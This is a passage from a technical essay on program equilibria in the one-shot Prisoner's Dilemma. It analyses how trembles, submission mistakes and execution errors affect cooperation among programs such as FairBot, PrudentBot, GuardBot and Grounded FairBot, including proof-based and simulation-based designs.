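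An outcome in which one program cooperates and the other defects isn't a Nash equilibrium here, because the exploited player could submit F and get at least 1 instead of 0. That leaves mutual cooperation as the only outcome of a proper equilibrium in which each player intends a single program. For example, the eight-program library of Duclaux and colleagues contains a FairBot, so mutual DefectBot fails Myerson's test there even though it passes Selten's.

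Without the restriction to a single intended program, a proper equilibrium can include mutual defection. Suppose a library contains FairBot, DefectBot and two CliqueBots that differ by one comment, and each player picks a CliqueBot by coin toss. The two programs match and cooperate in half of all games and both defect in the other half. This equilibrium is proper, and each player averages 2, while switching to FairBot or DefectBot would earn only 1.

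The argument can also fail when programs randomise. Suppose p cooperates with some program 10% of the time and that program cooperates with p 30% of the time. The other program then earns 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, so a player loses nothing by submitting it by mistake. But p earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 from the mistake, and Myerson's rule doesn't require this mistake to be rarer than F.

### A program that protects CooperateBot

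Myerson's rule removes mutual defection, but it does not favor the more forgiving of the cooperative programs. In the library of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, mutual PrudentBot was the only perfect equilibrium. Since every proper equilibrium is perfect and at least one must exist, it is also the only proper one, though adding one more program changes this result.

GuardBot is a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. It can check this by running the other program against CooperateBot, which causes no infinite regress because CooperateBot ignores its opponent. Chivalry, from Glass's experiment, follows the same rule.

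GuardBot cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and itself. It defects against DefectBot and PrudentBot, both of which exploit CooperateBot. FairBot can prove that GuardBot will cooperate with it, so it cooperates. No proof exists that GuardBot will cooperate with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot defects. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardBot |
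|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **GuardBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The rows for FairBot and PrudentBot differ only in that PrudentBot earns 1 more against CooperateBot and 2 less against GuardBot. If the opponent slips to CooperateBot with probability a and to GuardBot with probability g, PrudentBot is better when a is greater than 2g, and FairBot is better when it is less. Selten's test allows either pattern of slips, so mutual FairBot and mutual PrudentBot both pass it.

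Mutual PrudentBot is not a proper equilibrium. Suppose both players intend to submit PrudentBot and expect 3. A player who submits GuardBot by mistake gets 1, a loss of 2, while a player who submits CooperateBot gets 0, a loss of 3. Under Myerson's rule, slips to CooperateBot must therefore be far rarer than slips to GuardBot. Then a < 2g, so FairBot earns more than PrudentBot.

If both players intend FairBot instead, slipping to CooperateBot or GuardBot doesn't lower a player's payoff as long as the opponent plays FairBot, because both programs earn 3 against it. The ranking then depends on how the two programs do when the opponent also makes a mistake. GuardBot does as well as CooperateBot against three of the programs and better against DefectBot and PrudentBot. It therefore earns slightly more on average, so slips to CooperateBot must again be rarer than slips to GuardBot.

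This comparison between GuardBot and CooperateBot holds whatever the players intend, so no proper equilibrium of this library includes PrudentBot. The three weakly dominated programs are also excluded, because FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot and GuardBot, and PrudentBot weakly dominates DefectBot. This leaves only mutual FairBot, which must be proper because Myerson's theorem guarantees that a proper equilibrium exists.

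We can also check this directly. For a small number t, let each player intend FairBot and make these mistakes:

| Submitted by mistake | Probability | Probability if t = 1% | Average payoff if t = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBot | t | 1% | 2.9801 |
| PrudentBot | t − t²/2 | 0.995% | 2.9801 |
| CooperateBot | t² | 0.01% | 2.9701 |
| DefectBot | t³ | 0.0001% | 1.0003 |

FairBot earns 2.999998. GuardBot and PrudentBot earn exactly the same, so the rule does not restrict their relative frequency. Each of the other programs is about a hundred times rarer than the next better one, and the ratio grows as t shrinks.

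Adding GuardBot thus changes the only proper equilibrium from mutual PrudentBot to mutual FairBot, although no player has a reason to submit GuardBot on purpose. Small mistakes can favor the more forgiving program if players sometimes mistakenly submit programs that punish others for exploiting unconditional cooperators.

### Do mistakes really follow cost?

Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, object that Myerson's rule comes from outside the game. Players never decide how likely their mistakes are, and nothing explains why the mistakes should fall into the required order. Myerson's appeal to effort suggests one explanation, that controlling mistakes is costly for players. But Kleppe and colleagues report that van Damme examined such control costs and found that they do not justify the rule. Fudenberg and He's survey of related refinements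 suggests why. Under standard assumptions about these costs, worse mistakes are less common, but the probabilities of all mistakes shrink at a similar rate, so worse mistakes do not become infinitely rarer than lesser ones, as the rule requires.

In the smaller examples, a much weaker assumption is enough. Mutual DefectBot fails in the three-program library if slips to CooperateBot are less than twice as common as slips to FairBot, and mutual PrudentBot fails in the five-program library if they are less than twice as common as slips to GuardBot. Both conditions hold if players make the mistake that lowers their payoff more no more often than the other one. That is not enough for the general result about mutual defection, which, as before, requires slips to the program that rewards only DefectBot to be less than two thirds as common as slips to FairBot.

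Kleppe and colleagues propose a different model that does produce the full rule. Each action has the same small chance of being unavailable, so every player ranks all their actions in advance and uses the first available one. For programs, we might imagine players submitting a ranked list of files to a server that rejects each file with a small probability ε. The server accepts the first choice with probability 1 − ε, the second with probability ε(1 − ε), and the third with probability ε²(1 − ε). A player who expects to meet DefectBot would rank CooperateBot below FairBot, because CooperateBot would earn less. In two-player games, the equilibria of this model are exactly Myerson's proper equilibria.

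This justifies the rule for back-up plans, but a file uploaded by accident was not chosen as a back-up. For accidents, the best argument for the rule is probably that people test their programs. Suppose a player means to submit DefectBot and tests the file against DefectBot, which they expect to face. If the file is really CooperateBot, it cooperates, and the player notices the mistake. If it is FairBot, it defects as expected, and the player doesn't notice. Testing therefore makes slips to CooperateBot rarer than slips to FairBot, and this ordering rules out mutual defection.

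The case for preferring FairBot to PrudentBot is weaker. A player who intends to submit PrudentBot and tests the file against PrudentBot expects mutual cooperation. GuardBot and CooperateBot would both fail that test, so it gives no reason to think that one mistake goes undetected more often than the other. If the player checks only their own program's action, the test even favors the wrong mistake, because it catches GuardBot, which defects, but misses CooperateBot, which cooperates as PrudentBot would have.

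Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) base perfect and proper equilibrium on a theory of individual decisions, in which trembles can describe a player's beliefs about unlikely behavior by the other player rather than accidents. Fudenberg and He treat trembles as deliberate experiments by players who want to learn how others play. In the three-program library, experiments would give the same order as Myerson's rule. FairBot does at least as well as CooperateBot against every program there, so a player who usually submits DefectBot and wants to try something else has no reason to try CooperateBot.

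### Allowing for every pattern of mistakes

If we don't know which mistakes are more common, we could require an equilibrium to withstand them whatever their relative frequencies. True perfection, often called strict perfection, requires this, and mutual FairBot satisfied it in the three-program library. However, Acar and Meir note that some games have no such equilibrium, and the five-program library is one of them. FairBot stops being a best response when slips to CooperateBot are more than twice as common as slips to GuardBot, and PrudentBot stops being one when they are less than twice as common. A mixture of the two fails in both cases, and every other program is weakly dominated.

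In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens responded to this kind of problem by looking for sets of equilibria instead of single ones. As van Damme describes their definition, a set of equilibria is stable if every game with sufficiently small mistakes has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Which member it is close to may depend on the mistakes.

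In the five-program library, the stable set consists of four equilibria, in which each player submits either FairBot or PrudentBot. Each player's choice depends on the other's pattern of mistakes, so each of the four combinations is the only equilibrium under some pattern. All four give both players a payoff of 3. Stability therefore supports cooperation and excludes mutual defection here, but it does not determine which of the two programs a player submits.

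Another reason to hesitate before accepting Myerson's choice of FairBot is that it depends on how the options are listed. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a solution should not change when we list, as a separate option, a random mixture that players could already have chosen. Proper equilibrium violates this principle in the five-program library. Suppose we add the option of tossing a coin and submitting PrudentBot on heads and CooperateBot on tails. Against PrudentBot, this option averages 1.5, so choosing it by mistake lowers a player's payoff by 1.5, while submitting GuardBot still lowers it by 2. Myerson's rule therefore makes the coin toss far more likely than GuardBot. Half of the tosses end in CooperateBot, which makes PrudentBot the best response again. Mutual PrudentBot becomes proper alongside mutual FairBot, even though players could already randomize this way. Van Damme reports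 that Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets do satisfy the principle.

The player must toss this coin before submitting a program. A program that tosses the coin itself is different, because the opponent can read the program before the coin lands. FairBot cooperates with both CooperateBot and PrudentBot, but it would defect against a program that chooses between those two at random if that program might defect against FairBot.

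Deleting weakly dominated programs one at a time has a similar problem, because the result depends on the order of deletion. FairBot weakly dominates both CooperateBot and GuardBot, so we can delete either one first. If we delete CooperateBot first, PrudentBot has nothing left to exploit and FairBot weakly dominates it. If we delete GuardBot first, PrudentBot no longer loses anything by exploiting CooperateBot and weakly dominates FairBot.

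### What no test of this kind can remove

All of these refinements leave strict equilibria alone, and programs that check for an exact match can produce a great many of them. Suppose player 1's program cooperates with probability x if the other file is exactly the expected one, player 2's program does the same with probability y, and both defect if the file is different. The players earn

player 1: 1 + 3y − x  
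player 2: 1 + 3x − y.

A player who submits any other program is certain to face defection and gets at most 1. The equilibrium is therefore strict whenever both payoffs are above 1, which happens when x is less than 3y and y is less than 3x. Every payoff pair in Tennenholtz's folk theorem that gives both players strictly more than the guaranteed minimum has an equilibrium of this kind.

If both players submit a program that cooperates with probability 0.1 when it meets an exact copy and otherwise defects, each earns 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least 0.2, so the equilibrium is strict. In a finite library, it is also perfect, proper and strictly perfect, and it forms a stable set on its own.

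We can work out how large the mistakes may be before such an equilibrium breaks down. Let u be a player's equilibrium payoff and δ the total probability of a mistake by the opponent. The intended program earns at least (1 − δ)u + δ, since it defects against every wrong file. Any other program earns at most (1 − δ) + 4δ. The intended program is therefore better whenever

δ < (u − 1)/(u + 2).

For two CliqueBots, u is 3 and the limit is 40%, as before. For the programs that earn 1.2, the limit is 6.25%, again whatever the mistakes are.

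Myerson's rule can remove only equilibria in which a player gets exactly 1 and has nothing to lose by deviating. Mutual defection is one example. In another, player 1's program always cooperates on an exact match and player 2's cooperates one third of the time, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets about 3.67. If the library also contains FairBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, player 1 does better by submitting FairBot, for the same reason as in mutual DefectBot.

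But two exact-match programs that cooperate just once in a thousand games form a strict equilibrium, in which each earns 1.002. The rule therefore excludes mutual defection but allows outcomes that are almost indistinguishable from it.

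## Execution errors among programs that simulate each other

So far, players have sometimes submitted the wrong program, but every program has run correctly. Suppose now that both players submit the programs they intended, but whenever a program returns an action, the machine registers the opposite action with a small probability d. This is a particular problem for programs that simulate each other, because errors can occur inside a simulation as well as in the real game. A program may then react to a defection that came from an error rather than from the other program's code.

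Grounded FairBot is the simplest program of this kind. For almost any choice of its parameter ε, an arbitrarily small error rate makes CooperateBot or DefectBot a better submission. This and the other results about errors below are calculated from the definitions and seem to be unpublished.

### A repeated game inside one program

When two Grounded FairBots meet, each run cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its answer. With ε = 10%, the chain of simulations continues past n runs with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten runs and 0.5% for fifty. This probability goes to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

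The answers then come back in reverse order, so the last run to start corresponds to the first round of tit for tat, and the run that started it corresponds to the second. The program that started the chain finishes last, and only its action counts. Because each run has the same chance of ending the chain, the process resembles a repeated game that stops at a random time. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. Oesterheld allows the other to have ε = 0, in which case it always runs its opponent, and only the opponent can end the chain.

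The analogy with a repeated game has limits. The earlier rounds are only simulated, so they yield no payoffs. Each player's program also runs its own chain of simulations with its own random draws, so the two real actions may come from simulated games of different lengths. And each run receives only the other program's latest move. Oesterheld's construction turns any repeated-game strategy that needs no other information into a program, and an opponent can outscore that program by as much as it could outscore the strategy.

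In an interview with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld described a similar scheme in which the player, rather than the program, makes the random draw. The player draws from a ladder of programs, with CooperateBot at the bottom, then GuardBot, then a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with GuardBot, and so on. An opponent who meets CooperateBot has a reason to cooperate with it, because a program higher up the ladder may be simulating that encounter to decide what to do.

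Filan objected that long chains are wasteful, since two Grounded FairBots with a small ε simulate each other many times before reaching a result that was certain from the start. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could analyse the two programs, work out that the chain starts with cooperation and then only copies it, and return "cooperate" without running anything. This shortcut would also avoid the errors discussed next, because it skips the runs in which they happen, but it would help only against programs that the compiler recognises.

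### How errors travel up the chain

Let e be the total probability that a program cooperates regardless of what its simulation returns. For Grounded FairBot as written, e = ε. If the program is modified to also forgive a simulated defection with probability g, then 1 − e = (1 − ε)(1 − g). The two kinds of generosity have the same effect on behaviour, but only ε affects the length of the simulation chain, which gets shorter as ε increases.

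When two such programs meet, let y be the probability that the machine registers a defection. A program's code returns "defect" only if it relies on the simulation and the simulation came back as a defection, which has probability (1 − e)y. The machine then flips the result with probability d, so

y = (1 − d)(1 − e)y + d[1 − (1 − e)y].

Solving for y gives

y = d / [1 − (1 − 2d)(1 − e)].

The next table shows what this means when the machine makes an error in one out of a hundred outputs. The last three columns give each program's average payoff against Grounded FairBot.

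| e | Defection rate between two Grounded FairBots | Grounded FairBot earns | CooperateBot earns | DefectBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 2.33 | 2.95 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 2.83 | 2.95 | 1.34 |
| 2/3 | 1.5% | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

With e = ε = 0.01, an average chain contains a hundred runs and therefore about one error. Every run above the error copies it, unless the program cooperates outright or a second error reverses the first. Errors spread because the program passes answers along faithfully, which is also the feature that made it work.

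Grounded FairBot's defection rate depends on how large the error rate d is relative to ε. If we fix ε and let d go to zero, the defection rate also goes to zero. If we fix d and let ε go to zero, it goes to one half, however small d is. When both are small and equal, it is about one third, so an error rate of 1% isn't small for a Grounded FairBot with ε = 1%. Anyone stating a result about "small errors" therefore has to specify what the errors are small compared with.

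The repeated game has the same problem. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat does far worse even at arbitrarily low noise levels. At a defection rate of one half, each player averages 2, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

### Why CooperateBot does better

A low defection rate is good for the players, but it does not make the pair an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 submits Grounded FairBot and player 2 submits some program that cooperates with probability q against it, after errors. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, so its simulation also returns cooperation with probability q. The machine then registers cooperation for player 1 with probability

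d + (1 − 2d)[e + (1 − e)q].

By the payoff rule, player 2 earns 1 plus three times this probability, minus q. Let k = (1 − 2d)(1 − e), which measures how strongly Grounded FairBot responds to its opponent. If player 2 raises q by one percentage point, player 1's cooperation rises by k points. Player 2's payoff thus changes at the rate

3k − 1.

When k is above 1/3, player 2 should cooperate as often as possible. CooperateBot cooperates with the highest probability the machine allows, q = 1 − d. Grounded FairBot cooperates less often because it sometimes copies a simulated error, so CooperateBot earns strictly more. For any fixed e below 2/3, this is true however small d is. Without errors, both programs would cooperate with certainty and earn the same, which is why Oesterheld could prove that the whole range up to 2/3 works.

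When k is below 1/3, the response is too weak to deter anybody, and DefectBot is the best reply. Two Grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium only if k is exactly 1/3, which requires

e = 1 − 1/[3(1 − 2d)].

This is 0.63 at an error rate of 5% and 0.66 at 1%. It approaches 2/3, the top of Oesterheld's range, as the error rate goes to zero.

Retaliation works only when k = 1/3. If a program defects slightly more often in response to simulated defections, its player gains 1 from each extra defection. But the other program simulates this one too and responds by defecting k times as often, so the player loses 3k. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile only if 3k is at most 1, while the threat of retaliation deters defection only if 3k is at least 1.

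Even at the exact value, the equilibrium is weak, because Player 2's payoff no longer depends on q and every program earns the same against Grounded FairBot. The value also depends on the error rate, so a program written for one rate is not in equilibrium at another. With e fixed at 2/3, DefectBot beats Grounded FairBot by about 0.02 when d is 1%. Selten's approach would require a single version of the program to remain in equilibrium along a whole sequence of vanishing errors, but here the program has to change slightly as the error rate falls.

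The problem arises because both programs rely on simulation. Suppose player 1 submits Grounded FairBot with e = 0.1, and player 2 submits a program that compares files and cooperates only with that exact Grounded FairBot. Player 2's program always returns "cooperate" against it, which is the best possible reply. If player 1 switches to any other file, player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets little more than 1 instead of about 3. This pair is an equilibrium at every small error rate, because execution errors don't change the code being compared. Programs that search for proofs also face a different problem. With errors, no program is certain to cooperate, so the proof has to show that the probability of cooperation is above some threshold.

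Submission errors can also come to Grounded FairBot's aid, because they give it something worth retaliating against. Take a library of Grounded FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and suppose that a player who intends Grounded FairBot submits DefectBot by mistake with probability δ. CooperateBot then gives up more than Grounded FairBot against these mistakes. When all errors are rare, Grounded FairBot is the best submission if

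δ > d(2 − 3e)/e.

Grounded FairBot is worth submitting only if players submit DefectBot by mistake often enough relative to execution errors. These mistakes must be more than 17 times as common as execution errors at e = 0.1, but only more common at e = 1/2.

### Generosity is allowed but not required

Repeated games have an established remedy for noise. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity repairs tit for tat. Ohtsuki credits generous tit for tat to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. This strategy cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives a defection with some probability g. In a long repeated game with the payoffs used here, cooperating once lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the probability that the other player cooperates in the next round by 1 − g, which is worth 3(1 − g). The loss equals the gain at g = 2/3, the same number as before.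 With the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit for tat forgives only a third of defections.

The match with Grounded FairBot is close because the trade-off is the same. More generosity stops errors from spreading but weakens the incentive to cooperate, and 2/3 is the most generous a program can be before defection gives a higher payoff than cooperation.

Molander adds that a player can be generous without risking exploitation. For programs, this is true only in the sense that the opponent has no reason to defect. Without errors, DefectBot earns 1 + 3e against Grounded FairBot and leaves it with 1 − e. At e = 0.1, the payoffs are 1.3 and 0.9. At e = 2/3, they are 3 and 0.33, so the opponent does just as well by defecting as by cooperating, while Grounded FairBot's player loses heavily. A player who expects even a few DefectBots might well prefer a smaller e and accept more mistaken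 defections.

Execution errors do not necessarily select generous programs. The most generous Grounded FairBot is the only one that survives, but all Grounded FairBots cooperate when they do not run the opponent. Consider instead a program that, with probability 0.34, runs the opponent and copies its action, and otherwise cooperates with probability s. At s = 1, this is the Grounded FairBot that survives an error rate of 1%. A smaller s makes the program less cooperative without changing how strongly it responds to its opponent. The opponent's payoff therefore still does not depend on q, and two copies of the program are in equilibrium for every s from 0 to 1.

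Errors determine how strongly a program of this type must respond, but not how much it cooperates. At an error rate of 1%, two copies earn 2.97 each with s = 1, 2 each with s = 1/2, and 1.03 each with s = 0, where they almost always defect. These equilibria are equally stable because every program is a best reply in each of them.

### Remembering more than the last move

Grounded FairBot can't distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified one. If program A defects because it simulated a defection by program B, B responds to A's retaliation with another defection. To determine whether a defection was retaliation, a program also needs its own move from the previous round.

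With Oesterheld's original construction, this is impossible, because finding out both players' last moves takes two simulations, and each of them would start two more. The number of runs nearly doubles at every level, faster than the random draws can end them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that for ε below 1/2, the process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs would run forever with probability at least 8/9.

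The paper's solution is to give all programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program looks for the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.31, 0.04. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so three imaginary rounds come before the real one. To find out what happened in the latest of these, the program drops the first number and runs both programs on the rest of the list. That list begins 0.83, 0.31, 0.04, so two rounds come before this one. Dropping more numbers gives the earlier rounds, back to the run whose list begins with 0.04, where the programs act without any history. Because the programs share the list, all simulations end at the same point, however many a program starts.

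This process always finishes, but its average running time is infinite when ε is below 1/2 because the programs compute the same rounds repeatedly. If the machine stores and reuses each result, the average time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

The average payoffs then equal ε times the total payoffs in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The paper uses this to derive a folk theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs can reach any pair of payoffs that the players could achieve by randomising together, as long as both players get more than 1. A program might use private random numbers to behave differently in the simulation and in reality. The machine therefore marks the output of any simulated program that reads private numbers, and other programs can treat the mark as a defection.

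A program can now play win-stay, lose-shift, which Ohtsuki attributes to Nowak and Sigmund (1993). It starts by cooperating, then repeats its last action if the other player cooperated and switches if the other player defected. This means it cooperates after rounds in which both players did the same thing and defects after all others. If two such programs are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round. They then return to cooperating because their last actions matched.

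To check the incentives, consider a program that departs from this pattern in just one round by defecting when it should cooperate. It gains T − R, which is 4 − 3. If there is another round, which has probability 1 − ε, both programs defect in it and the deviator loses R − P, which is 3 − 1. After that, they cooperate again. The deviation doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − ε)(R − P).

With our payoffs, ε must be at most 1/2. Cooperating when the program should defect is never worthwhile, because it immediately lowers the payoff by 1 and delays the return to cooperation.

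If ε is below 1/2, both kinds of deviation make a player strictly worse off, so small errors cannot make deviating profitable the way they did for Grounded FairBot. When both programs see the errors, the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by (1 − 2d)². For ε = 0.1, the equilibrium holds at error rates up to about 12.7%.

Errors also do much less damage. As long as the two programs share a record of past rounds, their code returns the same action, so their registered actions differ only if the machine flips exactly one of them. This happens with probability 2d(1 − d) in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, so an error affects only one further round. With an error rate of 1% and ε = 0.01, two win-stay, lose-shift programs defect 2.9% of the time, compared with 34% for two Grounded FairBots.

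### Other strategies with a shared record

If win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake against CooperateBot, though, it gets 4, counts this as a win, and keeps defecting until another error occurs. In the podcast, Oesterheld suggested that a tit-for-tat player who suspects that the opponent always cooperates might defect once, say in round 20, to find out. Win-stay, lose-shift needs no deliberate test, because its accidental defections serve the same purpose. It does badly against DefectBot, however, because it cooperates every other round to try for a better result. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot earns 2.58 and win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.47.

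Contrite tit for tat, which Ohtsuki traces to Robert Sugden in 1986, makes better use of the record by tracking each player's standing. A player who defects when the strategy called for cooperation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating once. The strategy cooperates if its own standing is bad or the other player's is good, and defects otherwise. A player who defects by mistake then cooperates and accepts one defection in return, after which both cooperate. A player who defects deliberately gains 1 and then loses 3 in the next round, so the strategy is a strict equilibrium for ε below 2/3.

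Grim trigger, at the other extreme, cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. The next table compares these strategies at an error rate of 1%, assuming the programs share one record.

| Strategy | Defects against itself, ε = 0.1 | Defects against itself, ε = 0.01 | Defects against CooperateBot, ε = 0.1 | In equilibrium with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 8.5% | 34% | 1.9% | no |
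| Contrite tit for tat | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.7% | 2.9% | 14% | yes |
| Grim trigger | 16% | 66% | 16% | yes |

Longer memory therefore makes both forgiving and unforgiving equilibria possible. The forgiving ones are much more robust than the single knife-edge case of Grounded FairBot. Grim trigger, which is unforgiving, withstands small errors as contrite tit for tat does, but it does so by defecting in most games when ε is small. DefectBot also withstands small errors.

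In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which noise sometimes changed their intended actions. When the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Grounded FairBot can imitate this only by forgiving at random, because it has no way to determine whether a defection is the first. The subjects also used a wide variety of strategies, which fits the finding that stability alone permits many options.

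### Do both programs see the same errors?

The figures for the last three strategies assume that the machine runs each imaginary round once and stores the result, including any errors. The paper introduces storage to save time, but when errors can occur, storage also ensures that all simulated programs react to the same past.

Suppose instead that the machine stores nothing and makes new errors each time it runs a round. When a win-stay, lose-shift program looks up the last round, it runs both programs again, and each of these runs its own version of the round before. If y is the defection rate in one round, the two simulated actions differ with probability 2y(1 − y), and the defection rate in the next round is

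d + (1 − 2d) · 2y(1 − y).

While y is small, this slightly more than doubles it. With an error rate of 1%, the programs defect 1% of the time if there are no earlier rounds, 2.9% if there is one, 13% if there are three, and almost 50% if there are eight. Averaged over games of all lengths with ε = 0.1, the defection rate is 32% instead of 2.7%. CooperateBot then earns 2.59 against win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 2.36 against itself, so mutual win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium. Without a common record, the second simulation, which was meant to put errors in context, introduces more of them.

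If the machine can store results, it can also correct most of the errors in them. It could run every imaginary round three times on the same random numbers and store the majority result. A deliberate defection would appear in all three runs, because a program returns the same action whenever it receives the same input, while a random error would rarely appear in more than one. This would reduce the defection rate of win-stay, lose-shift from 2.7% to about 1.05%. Nearly all the remaining defections would come from errors in the real action, which simulation cannot correct.

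In an intermediate case, each player has a separate machine that stores a single record, and the two machines make different errors. Each program recovers from errors within its own record, but the records disagree, so one program may defect to get past an error that the other machine never made. With the payoffs used here, the average payoffs are the same whether the two programs defect in the same games or in different ones, because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses this property to prove a folk theorem for programs that have no shared random numbers.

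In games without this property, a shared past can be essential even if the machine never errs. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold while the others cooperate, the runaway gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by each hiring a lawyer, and then everybody gets 9. One lawyer alone does not stop a pirate who runs, so the other two must punish at the same time.

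With shared random numbers, the other two pirates' programs simulate the same defection and both hire lawyers. Without them, the first pirate can submit a program that uses private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. The other two then detect this independently, and often only one of them hires a lawyer. Whatever punishment they choose, the first pirate averages at least 10.66, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. The paper proves that, without shared random numbers, no equilibrium of programs that work only by running other programs can keep all three pirates cooperating.

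## Execution errors among programs that prove things about each other

FairBot never runs its opponent, so it can't copy a simulated mistake as Grounded FairBot does, but execution errors can make the proof it needs impossible. If the machine reverses each action with probability d, no program, not even CooperateBot, is certain to cooperate, so a sound proof system can't prove that one is. Two FairBots that require certainty therefore defect against each other at any error rate above zero, although they cooperate when the rate is zero.

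### Proving that cooperation is likely

The natural remedy is for FairBot to require less than certain cooperation. FairBot with threshold q cooperates if it finds a proof that, with probability at least q, the machine will register cooperation by the other program. Otherwise it defects. The results about this program follow from the definitions and seem to be unpublished.

Such a program needs a proof system that can handle probabilities. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld treats a randomising program as a deterministic program that reads an endless string of random bits. We can describe execution errors in the same way. For an error rate of 1/128, the machine reverses the program's action whenever the first seven bits are all 0. To prove that a program cooperates with probability at least 0.99, it is enough to show that the machine outputs cooperation for 127 of the 128 possible values of those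 seven bits.

When two copies of this FairBot meet and q is at most 1 − d, the earlier argument from Löb's theorem still works. A proof that both copies meet the threshold would make them return "cooperate", and the machine would then register cooperation with probability 1 − d, which is at least q. The proof system can verify this if its assumptions include the error rate, so both programs return "cooperate".

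If FairBot's threshold q is above 1 − d, it defects against everyone. A program that returns "cooperate" with probability x has its cooperation registered with probability d + (1 − 2d)x, which is at most 1 − d when d is below 1/2. No opponent can meet the threshold, and because its proof system is sound, FairBot never finds a proof that one does. If q is at most d, every opponent meets the threshold, and FairBot acts like CooperateBot.

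A threshold below 1 − d makes cooperation possible, but it also lets an opponent cooperate less often than it could. Against FairBot with threshold q, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate with probability exactly q after errors. FairBot still cooperates with probability 1 − d, so the opponent gains 1 − d − q compared with submitting another FairBot. The player who submitted FairBot loses three times as much. The next table shows the payoffs for an error rate of 1%.

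| Threshold q | Two copies earn | Best reply earns | FairBot then earns | Are two copies in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | yes, but they defect |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 | yes |
| 0.9 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 2.71 | no |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.47 | 1.51 | no |

Two cooperating copies are in exact equilibrium only at q = 1 − d. Like the equilibrium value for Grounded FairBot, this threshold depends on the error rate d, but setting it slightly too high is worse than setting it slightly too low. Suppose both players choose q = 0.99. If the error rate is 1.1%, cooperation collapses and each gets 1.022. If it is 0.9%, an opponent can gain only 0.001 by cooperating less. A player who is unsure of the error rate should therefore choose a slightly lower threshold.

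Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a related program called PDUPOC, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. They show that the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. For q = 0.9, these values are 80% and 81%.

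In their version, the program randomises and the machine makes no errors. If the machine makes errors and the proofs concern registered actions, two PDUPOCs with q above 1/2 stop cooperating at any error rate. With q = 0.9 and an error rate d of 1%, the machine registers cooperation with probability at most 0.892, just below the 0.9 that each program requires of the other. The programs can avoid this by returning "cooperate" with probability (q − d)/(1 − 2d), or about 0.908.

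The corrected program cooperates no more than it requires of its opponent, so an opponent can't gain by cooperating less. Two copies earn 1 + 2q each and are in equilibrium for every q between d and 1 − d. Execution errors therefore prevent the programs from requiring cooperation with certainty in equilibrium, but still allow much lower requirements, including q = 1/2, at which each player earns only 2.

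All these programs prove statements about probabilities, which is different from believing a statement with some probability. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Löb's theorem fails when probabilistic belief replaces proof. One suggested substitute is Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. *Payor's Lemma* says it may have a probabilistic version. Yudhister's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that agents with different probability thresholds would cooperate by such a lemma, but a commenter objects that the argument relies on a false assumption about how probability relates to proof. The result for FairBot therefore does not automatically extend to programs that only estimate what their opponents will do.

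### Intended and registered actions

FairBot can instead be defined to cooperate if it can prove that the other program returns "cooperate", whatever the machine then registers. The errors happen after the code has finished, so they don't affect the original argument by Löb's theorem. Both programs return "cooperate", and each player earns 3 − 2d on average.

FairBot returns "cooperate" only if its opponent provably returns "cooperate", in which case the opponent also earns 3 − 2d. Against any other opponent, FairBot returns "defect", and the opponent earns at most 1 + 2d. Two such FairBots are therefore in equilibrium at every error rate below 1/2, and the program has no threshold that must be adjusted to the error rate.

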